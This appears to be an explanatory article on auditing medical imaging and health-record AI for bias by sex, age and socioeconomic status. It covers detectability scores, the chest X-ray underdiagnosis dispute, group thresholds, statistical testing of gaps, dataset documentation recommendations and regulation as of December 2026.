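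Doctors give these treatments to very ill patients, so a model that uses them may be predicting death partly from what the doctors already believed. That is acceptable if the model compares death rates between hospitals, but it defeats the purpose of a model meant to warn doctors early.

Drenkow and colleagues tried six types of algorithm for predicting the attributes in this dataset. The detectability scores broadly agreed with how well they could recover the same attributes from a trained mortality model, with rank correlations from 0.75 to 0.92. The results varied enough between algorithms that they suggest using several together.

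The third dataset consisted of 5,201 short extracts from clinical notes at Johns Hopkins. Each contained a potentially stigmatising term with ten words on either side, and doctors and a research assistant had judged whether the term was stigmatising. The three tasks covered doubts about a patient's honesty, remarks on whether the patient followed advice, and descriptions of appearance or behaviour. As mentioned earlier, the hospital department was more informative than sex in the last two tasks.

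In the task on doubts about honesty, all the attributes had low utility, but sex had the highest detectability of any attribute across the three tasks. This may be because the terms for that task include "claims" and "insists", which often follow "he" or "she". It was unclear whether to treat the notes as the cause or the result of the label, so the team calculated detectability both ways and found little difference.

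### What the scores leave open

G-AUDIT ranks hypotheses about a dataset. It doesn't establish that a model will use any of the attributes; finding that out requires training a model and testing it. No fixed score separates safe attributes from dangerous ones, because scores aren't comparable between datasets.

The method also covers only recorded attributes, and many hospitals don't record income. ICT&health describes a set of skin photographs from two clinics with different cameras, one a cancer clinic that often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A ruler would be a strong clue to cancer, but it wasn't among the seven attributes in the 2025 audit, so the method could reveal it only through something related, such as image size. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) reports that clinicians' pen marks on the skin led a model to raise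 40% more false alarms. ICT&health also mentions a model that was meant to identify people's gender from photographs of their eyes but relied mainly on mascara, which hospitals don't record.

A high score doesn't show whether an attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate predictor. Skin cancer becomes more common with age, so age would have some utility even in a perfectly collected dataset. Drenkow and colleagues say that experts in the disease have to decide which high-scoring attributes are reasonable. A doctor can easily judge image height, but judging age requires knowing how much of its association with cancer comes from biology and how much from how the clinics chose their patients.

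A low utility doesn't rule out a problem either. In the earlier example of undertesting, where the labels missed a fifth of the cases in men and half of those in women, sex has a utility of only 0.003 bits. Utility measures how strongly a variable is associated with the recorded label, and when the disease is uncommon, even a large difference in missed diagnoses changes few labels. The score of 0.003 for sex in the skin images is therefore no evidence that the labels are equally accurate for men and women.

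Other detection methods can supplement the ranking once a model exists. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) compared 12 ways of finding shortcuts in a model's features, using artificial data with shortcuts of known strength. Three methods reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to report a shortcut eliminated these false alarms, but would have missed a weak shortcut that only five detected.

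## Measuring performance by group and separating the variables

G-AUDIT examines a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it. Once a model exists, an auditor can also calculate its sensitivity and false positive rate for each group of patients. The calculation is simple, but finding out why the rates differ between groups is much harder. Researchers have argued about the reasons since a 2021 study of chest X-rays.

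### The underdiagnosis dispute

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, separately and combined. They used the same threshold for all patients and measured underdiagnosis as the false positive rate for the label "no finding", since a false positive is a sick patient classified as healthy.

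In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, people on Medicaid, and Black and Hispanic patients. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and the combined data. In ChestX-ray14, however, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. The insurance comparison excluded Medicare patients because they are mostly old.

The groups with the most underdiagnosis also had the fewest healthy patients whom the model wrongly called sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more mistakes of both kinds. For women and young people, the disparity was reversed when measured as the share of patients called healthy who were actually ill. That share was lower in these groups because fewer of their members were ill in the first place.

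Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in a reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, that such gaps can arise from differences between the groups. In CheXpert, 7 to 9% of women over 40 had the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14 to 21% of women under 40. A model trained on these data is likely to give young women higher "no finding" scores. At a shared threshold, it will then wrongly clear a larger share of ill young women than of ill older women. Developers can correct for this by resampling or reweighting the data, or by changing the threshold.

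Wrong labels are harder to deal with. The 2021 study split each archive at random, so any diagnoses that doctors had missed affected both the training and test labels. As in the undertesting example, a model that repeated the doctors' mistakes would look accurate. Bernhardt and colleagues also see a contradiction in the study's reasoning. The gap shows underdiagnosis only if the test labels are correct, but then the training labels, which come from the same source, should be correct too, and the model couldn't have learned the bias from them. In any case, the labels are noisy, since the program that labelled CheXpert had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding" when compared with radiologists. A second reply, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), made a similar point about confounders.

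Mottez and colleagues looked for label problems by comparing eight radiologists' readings of the same CheXpert images. On average, 9.3% of the radiologists disagreed with the majority about men's images and 9.6% about women's. When patients were split at age 70, the figures were 8.8% for the younger group and 10.0% for the older group. The team concluded that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps. This is weak evidence, because radiologists who overlook the same signs will agree, and the training labels came from a program that extracts them from radiology reports.

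Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They wrote that their labels might already contain doctors' bias. They also argued that a lower rate of disease in a group doesn't excuse more underdiagnosis, because the patients the model wrongly clears are worse off whatever the reason.

Lotfinia and colleagues later calculated that underdiagnosis in the 2021 study's MIMIC-CXR results differed by 12 percentage points across four groups defined by race and sex, when chance would produce a difference of about 4. The gap's existence is undisputed, but the remedy depends on its cause. A new threshold may be enough if young people's scores were higher because they were healthier, but missed diagnoses require new labels.

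### Worse ranking or an unsuitable threshold

Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 1.5. In group B, both averages are 0.3 higher than in group A. In group C, healthy patients average 0 but sick patients average only 1.0. The model flags anyone who scores above 1.0.

| Group | Average score, healthy | Average score, sick | AUROC | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
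|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 16% | 69% |
| B | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 24% | 79% |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 16% | 50% |

When the curves have equal width, the AUROC depends only on the distance d between their averages, in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In groups A and B, d is 1.5, which gives Φ(1.06) = 0.86. The error rates also depend on where the threshold lies. It is one standard deviation above the healthy average in group A but only 0.7 above it in group B, so the model flags more healthy people in B.

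A threshold of 1.3 for group B would give it the same error rates as group A, but no threshold can do this for group C. Lowering group C's threshold to 0.5 raises its sensitivity to 69%, but also raises its false positive rate to 31%, almost twice that of group A. Matching group A's error rates would require a better model or better data about group C's patients.

A quick check is whether sensitivity and the false positive rate are both higher in the same group, as they are in group B. Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, is 0.53 in group A, 0.55 in group B and 0.34 in group C.

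The 2021 results resemble groups A and B. If the scores are for "no finding", with older patients in group A and younger ones in group B, the model wrongly clears 24% of sick younger patients and 16% of sick older ones, and correctly clears 79% of healthy younger patients and 69% of healthy older ones. The model is more likely to label younger patients healthy, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded. But doctors' missed diagnoses and young people's better health would produce the same pattern.

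*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found the same pattern in a model trained on images and text together. In MIMIC-CXR, the model's false positive rate for "no finding" differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more false positives generally had fewer false negatives.

A model's AUROC for a group depends on which patients are in the group as well as on the model's quality. A group with more borderline cases will have a lower AUROC, even if the model analyzes every image equally well, because borderline cases are harder to rank than patients who are gravely ill or perfectly well.

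### Comparing patients of the same age

Gaps between groups can also come from a third variable. In the worked example at the start, the model detected 90% of sick old patients and 60% of sick young ones, and insurance had no bearing on the disease. Suppose insurance also had no bearing on the model's scores for patients of the same age. The model's sensitivity would still be 88% for publicly insured patients and 73% for privately insured ones, with false positive rates of 33% and 15%. Both gaps would exist only because most publicly insured patients are old.

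An auditor can remove this effect in several ways:

- **Stratifying** means calculating the rates separately in each age group, where the insurance gap in this example is zero. For a single figure, the auditor can average the age groups, using the same weights for both types of insurance.
- **Matching** on age, described earlier for training data, also works for test data, but it would discard most of the patients in this example.
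- **Test-set resampling** draws patients at random, with replacement, until both insurance groups have the same mix of ages. With equal numbers of old and young patients, sensitivity would be about 83% and the false positive rate 23% in both. This leaves nobody out on purpose, but drawing the same patient twice adds no information.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, used resampling to test the underdiagnosis finding. They trained networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set the threshold so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. They then resampled the test sets so that the race groups had equal numbers of images, similar ages and the same disease prevalence. For "no finding", the false positive rate in Black patients fell from 23% to 20% in CheXpert and from 25% to 21% in MIMIC-CXR. Some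 gaps remained for effusion. In CheXpert, for example, sensitivity was about 6 percentage points lower in Black patients than in White patients both before and after resampling.

Making "no finding" equally common can't have closed the gap by itself, because the false positive rate is calculated only from patients without that label. Matching the patients' ages probably closed most of the gap, perhaps along with a change in which diseases the sick patients had.

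Resampling removes only the differences that the researcher chooses to balance. Glocker and colleagues balanced the race groups but not the sexes. In MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate for "no finding" was 21% in women and 19% in men both before and after resampling. In CheXpert, sensitivity was 79% in both sexes before resampling, but 78% in women and 82% in men afterward.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other archive. The gaps stayed much the same, which suggested to them that the mix of test patients, rather than the models, was responsible. However, the labels in both archives came from the same kind of program, so both models could have learned the same mistakes.

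When there are many variables to hold constant, the strata become too small. Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting patients instead, so that the groups have the same distribution of the chosen variables. They also work out which measures should be equal if a model is as good as it can be:

- If the groups differ only in features that the model receives, such as age, error rates should be equal among patients with the same features, but not overall.
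- If the groups differ only in how common the disease is, and the model doesn't receive group membership, sensitivity and the false positive rate should be equal. The same score will then indicate a different risk in each group.

An auditor who expects every performance measure to be equal across groups will find fault with almost any model. Selection into the dataset can also make comparisons between groups misleading. If both the disease and a patient's group affect who enters the dataset, a model can be well calibrated in the data but not among patients in general.

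### A test of 133 models

Lotfinia and colleagues compared ranking with error rates on a much larger scale. They froze 13 publicly available networks and fitted a logistic regression to their features for each diagnosis. This produced 117 models for 13 chest X-ray findings, eight for skin cancer and eight for glaucoma. The ten datasets contained 702,206 images. Each model had one threshold for all groups and hospitals, set to catch 80% of the positive images in the validation data.

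For each model, the gap was the highest group value minus the lowest. This number can't be negative, so chance alone produces a gap. If four groups each have 100 sick patients and a true sensitivity of 80%, the best and worst groups will differ by about 8 percentage points on average. The team therefore estimated how large a gap to expect by chance:

1. Draw as many patients as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, and include all the images of each patient drawn.
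2. Recalculate the measure in each group, and subtract that group's original value so that only random variation remains.
3. Take the highest result minus the lowest.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The average is the gap expected by chance.

A real gap counted as significant if very few of the 1,000 random gaps were as large, after a correction for the number of models tested. The team drew patients rather than images because X-rays of the same person resemble each other. To show why this mattered, they shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant gap in the false positive rate 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% when the test drew patients.

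The table shows how many of the 117 chest X-ray models had a significant gap. It uses the four age bands given earlier, and "view" means the direction of the X-ray beam.

| Patients compared | Sex: AUROC | Sex: false positive rate | Age: AUROC | Age: false positive rate | Insurance: AUROC | Insurance: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 28 | 106 | 101 | 117 | 65 | 117 |
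| Within a hospital | 0 | 101–107 | 64 | 116 | 59 | 116 |
| Within a hospital and view | 0 | 101–107 | – | – | 38 | 117 |
| Within a hospital and age band | 0 | 101–107 | – | – | 0 | 18 |
| Within a hospital, view and age band | 0 | 101–107 | – | – | 0 | 38 |

**Sex** affected the error rates far more than the ranking. When the team tested each hospital separately, significant AUROC gaps appeared only in PadChest, in eight of 54 models. Seven of those eight models detected enlarged hearts, and all seven ranked women more accurately than men, with AUROCs 0.023 to 0.036 higher. In MIMIC-CXR, the sex with the lower false positive rate also had the lower sensitivity in 102 of the 117 models, the same pattern as in groups A and B. Chance would give about 59.

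For **age**, by contrast, about half of the models ranked patients significantly less accurately in some groups than in others, even within a single hospital, so a new threshold would not solve the whole problem. The median gap in false positive rate between age groups was even larger for skin images (32 percentage points) and retinal images (42 percentage points). None of the AUROC gaps for these images was significant, but the test sets were also much smaller.

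Insurance groups differ greatly in age, and their gaps in AUROC were not significant within age bands. Most of the gaps in the false positive rate also stopped being significant, but 18 models still had a significant gap, and 38 did when the team also held the view constant.

The study's main result was about race and was similar to its result for sex. No AUROC gap between race groups was significant in either hospital that recorded race, while gaps in the false positive rate were significant in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. This also held for 299 further models, whose networks the team had mostly trained itself. But when the team pooled all the hospitals, 40 of the original 117 models had a significant AUROC gap. The hospitals had different proportions of each race group, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between groups.

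Model performance can differ greatly between hospitals. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for finding pancreatic tumours on 85,355 CT scans from six collections. The best F1 scores within patient groups were about 0.70 to 0.74 in three collections but 0.30 to 0.35 in the other three. F1 partly depends on how common tumours are, so the lower scores don't mean the models were half as good on those scans. But if one collection has older patients than another, pooling the two could easily create an age gap in the scores.

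### What the test could detect

Finding no significant gaps is convincing only if the test could have detected them. For each comparison, Lotfinia and colleagues give a critical value, the smallest gap that would have been significant before the correction for multiple tests. For sex within a hospital, the median critical value for the AUROC was 0.035, so the test would probably have found a large sex gap in ranking. For insurance within a hospital and age band, it was 0.107, so the test could easily have missed an AUROC gap of 0.10, the difference between groups A and C in the example above.

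Even a true gap as large as the critical value would be statistically significant only about half the time. The team checked the test's power by shuffling the race labels and then adding random noise to the smallest group's scores. The test detected the resulting gap 25% of the time when the typical AUROC gap was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078.

The insurance results for the false positive rate have the same weakness. Within hospitals, the median gap was 8.9 percentage points, compared with 2.0 expected by chance. Within hospitals and age bands, the median gap was 6.3 points, but the gap expected by chance rose to 5.4 because the groups were smaller. The observed gap shrank by less than a third, so much of the loss of significance came from the extra noise. Age is probably a major cause of the insurance gaps, but the study can't show that it is the only one.

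The comparison is also weak evidence about poverty. The gap is between the highest and lowest of three insurance groups, and one of those is probably Medicare, whose patients are much older. Comparing Medicaid with private insurance would be more relevant, because their patients are more similar in age.

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested gaps published in nine other studies, using the group sizes those studies reported. Only one of 34 AUROC gaps was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or the false positive rate. Again, some of the AUROC tests had little power. Twenty of the 34 came from one study of abdominal CT scans, in which the smallest age group had 75 patients.

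### When adjustment hides a harm

A gap that disappears after adjustment still affects patients. In the insurance example, the model misses 27% of sick patients with private insurance and 12% of those with public insurance. Adjusting for age shows that the developer should improve the model for young people, but the model still misses the same patients.

Adjustment is more misleading when the variable held constant is a result of poverty or unequal treatment. Suppose a model detects 80% of cases on X-rays from modern machines and 60% on those from old portable ones. Clinics in poor areas have fewer modern machines, so 70% of poor patients have a portable X-ray, compared with 20% of other patients. The model's sensitivity is then 66% for poor patients and 76% for everyone else. An auditor who adjusted for the type of machine would find no gap and report that the model works equally well for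 both groups. But the model still misses more disease in poor patients because of the equipment available to them.

Adjusting for the direction of the X-ray beam can cause the same problem, because the direction partly reflects how ill the patient is. If people with poor insurance arrive later in their illness, comparing only patients who were X-rayed from the same direction removes part of the effect of late care. Age is safer to adjust for, because neither insurance nor income can change it.

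It is best to report both the unadjusted gap, which shows how many patients in each group the model misses, and the adjusted gap, which helps to locate the cause. Before adjusting, the auditor should draw a causal diagram to decide whether the variable being adjusted for is a confounder or a step on the path from poverty to a missed diagnosis.

### Audits with few expert labels

Auditors need labels they trust to measure error rates, and experts take a long time to produce them. Gao and Gronsbell (2026) cite estimates of 2 to 15 minutes to label a medical image and up to 10 minutes for a hospital discharge summary in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*. Their method, Infairness, combines a small set of labelled patients with a much larger unlabelled set.

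As a simplified example, suppose a hospital has run a model on 10,000 women, and experts label 200 of them, chosen at random.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled women | 60 | 140 |
| Of these, sick | 42 (70%) | 14 (10%) |
| All women | 2,600 | 7,400 |
| Estimated number sick | 1,820 | 740 |

Among the labelled women, the model's sensitivity is 42 / 56 = 75%. But by chance, flagged women made up 30% of the labelled sample and only 26% of all 10,000 women. In the sample, 70% of flagged women and 10% of unflagged women had the condition. Applying those rates to all 10,000 gives a sensitivity of 1,820 / 2,560 = 71%. The auditor does the same for men and compares the two results.

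Infairness replaces these two percentages with a regression fitted separately in each group. The regression estimates each unlabelled patient's chance of being sick from the model's score, whether the model flagged them, and other information such as age or test results. As long as the regression includes the score and the flag, the estimates will be close to the truth in large samples even if the regression's formula is wrong. Gao and Gronsbell contrast this with an earlier method that could give precise but biased estimates when its assumptions failed.

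In two real audits, one of health records and one of medical images, Infairness cut the variance of the estimates by about half, as doubling the number of labelled patients would. This reduces the margin of error by about 30%. It would save an auditor with 500 labelled images between 17 and 125 hours of expert time.

The method assumes that the experts label a random sample of the patients. An auditor therefore can't use the results of doctor-ordered tests as labels, because doctors choose whom to test. Each group also needs enough labelled patients to fit the regression, so the method is of limited use for the smallest groups. If the experts overlook disease more often in women, the audit's results will have the same bias, even though their margin of error is smaller.

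### Separate thresholds for each group

If a group differs from others only in its error rates, changing its threshold may be enough, but Lotfinia and colleagues didn't test any method of doing so.

In the example, raising group B's threshold to 1.3 would equalise the error rates, but sensitivity in group B would fall from 79% to 69%. Lowering group A's threshold to 0.7 would also equalise them, but would cause more false alarms in group A. The choice depends on whether a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary test.

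A stronger clinical objection is that separate thresholds can treat patients with the same risk differently, depending on how common the disease is in each group. If 20% of patients have it in both groups, a score of 1.0 indicates a risk of 27% in group A but only 19% in group B. A shared threshold of 1.0 would then flag people in B at a lower risk than people in A, and a threshold of 1.3 for B would be fairer. But if the disease affects 28% of group B, the same score indicates a risk of 27% in both groups. Raising the threshold for B would then deny its members a test that people in A with the same risk receive.

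The AUROC and error rates are the same in both situations, so an auditor also has to check calibration in each group to determine which threshold is right. If the scores are poorly calibrated, the developer can convert them into risks separately for each group and then apply one threshold to the risks. This is mathematically equivalent to using different thresholds for the raw scores, but it gives a medical reason for the difference. It still requires labels that are equally accurate in each group.

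Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise several practical objections:

- Small groups don't provide enough data to set a threshold reliably. With the 12 sick young women in the earlier audit example, each additional case that the model catches changes sensitivity by 8 percentage points.
- The number of thresholds multiplies with each characteristic. Two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance would need 24.
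- The hospital has to know each patient's group, and the recorded sex may be wrong.
- Equalising both error rates may require making the model worse for one group. To match group C, for example, a hospital would have to ignore the model's output for some patients in group A at random.

Age bands create another difficulty, because a patient's result could change from negative to positive on a birthday.

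The legal objection to a threshold based on sex or age is that it treats two people with the same score differently. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A shared threshold avoids this explicit distinction but may produce worse results for one group. A court's view may depend partly on whether the difference is biological, as Hoffmann and colleagues concluded about the COVID-19 algorithm. Separate troponin limits for men and women should therefore be easier to defend than separate thresholds for groups whose scores differ for unknown reasons.

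Adjusting for a technical variable can sometimes partly reduce performance gaps between groups. Lotter chose a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which reduced the sensitivity gap between race groups in MIMIC-CXR from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points, according to figures that Lotfinia and colleagues collected. The gap in false positive rates fell less, from 9.2 to 7.9 points. This approach needs no information about the patient and doesn't explicitly distinguish between groups. A hospital can also set its own threshold using its own patients, which corrects for differences between hospitals but not between groups within a hospital. Separate thresholds by sex or age make most sense where the groups are large, the labels are reliable and the same score clearly indicates a different risk in each group.

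## What has to be documented, and who requires it

Audits depend on facts that often only the people who built a dataset know, such as who filled in the sex field and which patients a filter removed. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, set out what they should write down in its *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies* (2023). The document has 29 items, 18 for organisations that publish datasets and 11 for those that use them. All 29 are voluntary, and the law covers only some of the same topics.

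### How the project reached its recommendations

Alderman and colleagues describe the process, which began in December 2021. The team reviewed existing standards, surveyed people who work with health data and drafted 30 items. It then ran a Delphi study, in which participants vote on drafts over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording between rounds. In the first round 194 people voted, and in the second 106. In the third, 71 people voted on a single late addition. Twenty-six people then met in Birmingham for two days in June 2023, reviewed 32 candidate items and dropped three.

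More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, but the 58 include countries where people only opened the drafts on the project's website. The voters came from 25 countries. The online rounds were unlikely to remove anything, because an item would be dropped only if 75% of voters wanted it out, and no item reached that threshold. A small group made all the cuts at the meeting, where an item needed 70% in favour to stay.

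The team tried the draft on datasets for COVID-19, mammography and heart failure. Still, a consensus study can only show that people consider the items worthwhile, not that models become fairer when developers follow them.

### What publishers should record

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| The dataset as a whole (6) | Plain-language summary; version and access; purpose, makers and funders; origin of the data and what patients were told; sampling and merging of sources; changes over time in patients, medical practice or equipment |
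| The people in it (3) | Groups present and missing; how each attribute got its values; attributes linked to unequal health, and the groups at risk |
| Errors and bias (6) | General limitations; altered or artificial data; missing data; bias from measurement and processing; exclusion during collection; bias in labels |
| Governance (3) | Ethics, permissions and privacy law; involvement of patients and the public; earlier assessments of bias or impact |

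The project was originally funded for work on race and ethnicity, but the team widened the scope. A footnote now lists sex, gender, age, socioeconomic status and occupation among the attributes that may be relevant. The publisher decides which attributes are relevant to a particular dataset and must give reasons if data on them are missing.

For each attribute, the publisher should explain how it was recorded, whether anyone recoded or derived it, and what share of the values are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". Alderman and colleagues add that patients should report these attributes themselves where possible, and that publishers should keep the original values alongside any altered ones. No item requires separate fields for sex and gender, but an honest account of how staff filled in a single field will at least show whether anyone knows if it records sex or gender.

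Here is part of an entry for an imaginary dataset of 20,000 adults whom two hospitals admitted with breathlessness. The label is heart failure.

| Topic | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recorded sex | Clerks copied it from referral letters or identity cards. F 10,400, M 9,500, other or unknown 100. Nobody recorded whether a value meant sex assigned at birth or gender identity. |
| Age | Software calculated it from date of birth at first admission. The 700 patients over 89 appear as "90 or older". |
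| Socioeconomic status | No income or education. The hospitals attached a neighbourhood deprivation score, in fifths, before deleting addresses. It is missing for 900 patients, 600 of whom had no fixed address. |
| Excluded patients | The hospitals removed 2,300 people with less than a year of earlier records. Of these, 41% lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 24% of those kept. |
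| Label | A discharge code. Doctors ordered the usual blood test for 61% of men and 54% of women, and untested patients count as negative. |

A published paper might reduce all this to "52% female, mean age 71". A developer who read only that line would have no reason to suspect that the label misses more cases in women. The developer also couldn't work out the row on excluded patients from the data, because those patients aren't in the file.

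### What users should report

The 11 items for developers and others who use datasets are:

1. Provide documentation of this kind for every dataset used.
2. Name in advance the groups that the model might serve badly.
3. Show that the data suit the intended patients and purpose.
4. Report any use of attributes such as sex as an input, proxy or label.
5. Report performance for the groups named in advance.
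6. Look for poor performance in other groups too.
7. Document any attempt to change performance between groups, including separate thresholds.
8. Report the limitations of the datasets and what they mean for the model.
9. Explain any mismatch between a dataset's purpose and the model's.
10. Report the findings of earlier assessments.
11. Plan how to monitor and reduce the remaining risks.

The order of the second and sixth items matters statistically. If a developer tested the 80 combinations of sex, age, deprivation and residence from the earlier example, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about four would show a significant gap even if the model worked equally well for everyone. A gap in a group named in advance is therefore stronger evidence than one found by searching through many groups.

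The third item sets no numerical threshold. Regulators told the team that they struggled to know where to set one, and the recommendations leave that open. Alderman and colleagues want users to write a reflective statement on each item instead of ticking a box, and they regard an openly explained gap as a strength. Poor hospitals can therefore use the scheme too, but a publisher can also satisfy it by writing "income not available" instead of paying to collect the data.

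### What the law requires in December 2026

Regulators, funders and journals could make the recommendations compulsory. For now, developers have to follow a mix of separate rules, few of which mention socioeconomic status.

| Rule | Sex and age | Socioeconomic status | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Not named, but part of a general duty on representative data | Same | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
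| US disclosure rule for record software | Included | Included | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| US non-discrimination rule, Section 1557 | Included | Not included | In force |
| FDA guidance on devices | Recommended subgroups | Not a usual subgroup | Advisory |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Protected characteristics | Not a protected characteristic | In force |

The EU has the most detailed rule. Article 10 of its AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination. Developers must also take steps to correct these biases and identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the people and the setting in which the system will operate. The Act does not define "sufficiently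 representative".

Developers don't have to comply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later one to products that other EU safety laws already cover, including most AI medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a category where these duties would not apply directly, so the later date may matter less. In the meantime, the EU's device law requires clinical evidence for the intended patients but has no section on training data.

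**The US rule on record software** has, since January 2025, required developers of certified software for patient records to provide 31 "source attributes", often called a model card, with any predictive tool they supply. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among the attributes a tool's use of demographic data and of social determinants of health, and a description of its training and test data, all in plain language.

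The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, abolished this requirement in its HTI-5 rule. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removed only 14, but it still ended the model card requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that developers will also no longer have to keep the information up to date or show that they manage the risks of their tools.

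Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for proposing to remove the cards: clinicians rarely opened them, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital committees that choose, buy and check such tools. Their point seems the stronger one, since a doctor on a night shift could hardly audit a training dataset. The expected saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, not just the cards, so it doesn't settle whether to remove them.

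Under Section 1557, hospitals that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals still have that duty, but software developers will no longer have to supply the document that contained this information. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, and again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital.

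**The FDA** reviews AI products that count as medical devices, which include software that analyses scans but not many of the tools that work from patient records. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that companies describe the patients in their data and report performance by sex, age and other characteristics. Such guidance isn't binding, and a company may propose another approach.

**Great Britain** has no equivalent of Article 10. Its device regulations date from 2002 and don't specify what a training dataset must contain. In 2021 the British regulator, the MHRA, agreed a set of principles with the FDA and Health Canada, including that datasets should represent the intended patients. The MHRA has also made STANDING Together part of its reform programme for medical software, as a tool for identifying bias. Neither step requires companies to publish anything. NHS bodies must consider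 equality when they buy a product, but poverty is not one of the Equality Act's protected characteristics, which include age, sex and gender reassignment.

### How far practice follows

*Reporting of demographic data and representativeness in machine learning models using electronic health records* (Bozkurt et al., 2020) reviewed 164 studies. Age was missing from 21% of them, gender from 24% and socioeconomic status from 92%. In the 2026 review by Chen, Li and Lin, described earlier, only 83 of the 171 studies reported sex. The two reviews selected different kinds of study, so they can't show whether reporting has got worse.

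Public information on authorised devices is scarcer still. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered 692 devices. The FDA's public summaries gave no age data for 81.6% of them and no socioeconomic data for 99.1%. Companies may have given the FDA more than the summaries contain, which would help the regulator but not a hospital deciding whether a device suits its patients.

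The approval route partly explains these gaps. Borfitz (2026), in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices*, interviewed Leo Anthony Celi and Rodrigo Gameiro, whose group found that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. Gameiro says more than 90% of AI devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. The existing device may have been approved in the same way, and the group traced one recent approval back to a product on sale in 1976. Unless the FDA asks for more, a company can get a device approved by matching it to an older one that nobody tested separately in women or old people.

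The group proposes three stages of evidence:

- before clearance, tests on past data from diverse and representative patients;
- around the time of clearance, a study that follows at least 500 new patients;
- afterwards, trials at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and subgroup analyses planned in advance.

Even 2,000 patients would be too few for some of those analyses. If half the patients are women and 10% of them have the disease, the trial will include about 100 women with the disease, and a sensitivity of 80% among them will have a margin of error of 8 percentage points. But in the earlier audit example, women under 40 with the disease made up 0.12% of patients, so a trial of 2,000 would include only two or three of them.

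Celi doubts that reporting rules alone will change much. He calls current reporting "performative" and expects people to find ways around checklists. STANDING Together raises some of the same concerns and therefore calls for written statements. It is unknown whether these are harder to fake.

### Privacy and the data an audit needs

The columns an auditor uses to find errors can also help an outsider identify patients. Under the recommendations, publishers should include attributes such as sex and age for each patient unless this would expose or endanger someone, in which case they should publish only totals. A user can compare totals with the intended population but can't calculate each group's error rate from them, because that requires knowing which group each misdiagnosed patient belongs to.

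EU privacy law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and gives special protection to some kinds, including data on health, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Sex, age and income don't have special protection on their own, but they become part of a person's health data in a medical record. The main legal obstacles to an audit of these three variables are therefore the general limit on collection and the risk that people could be identified.

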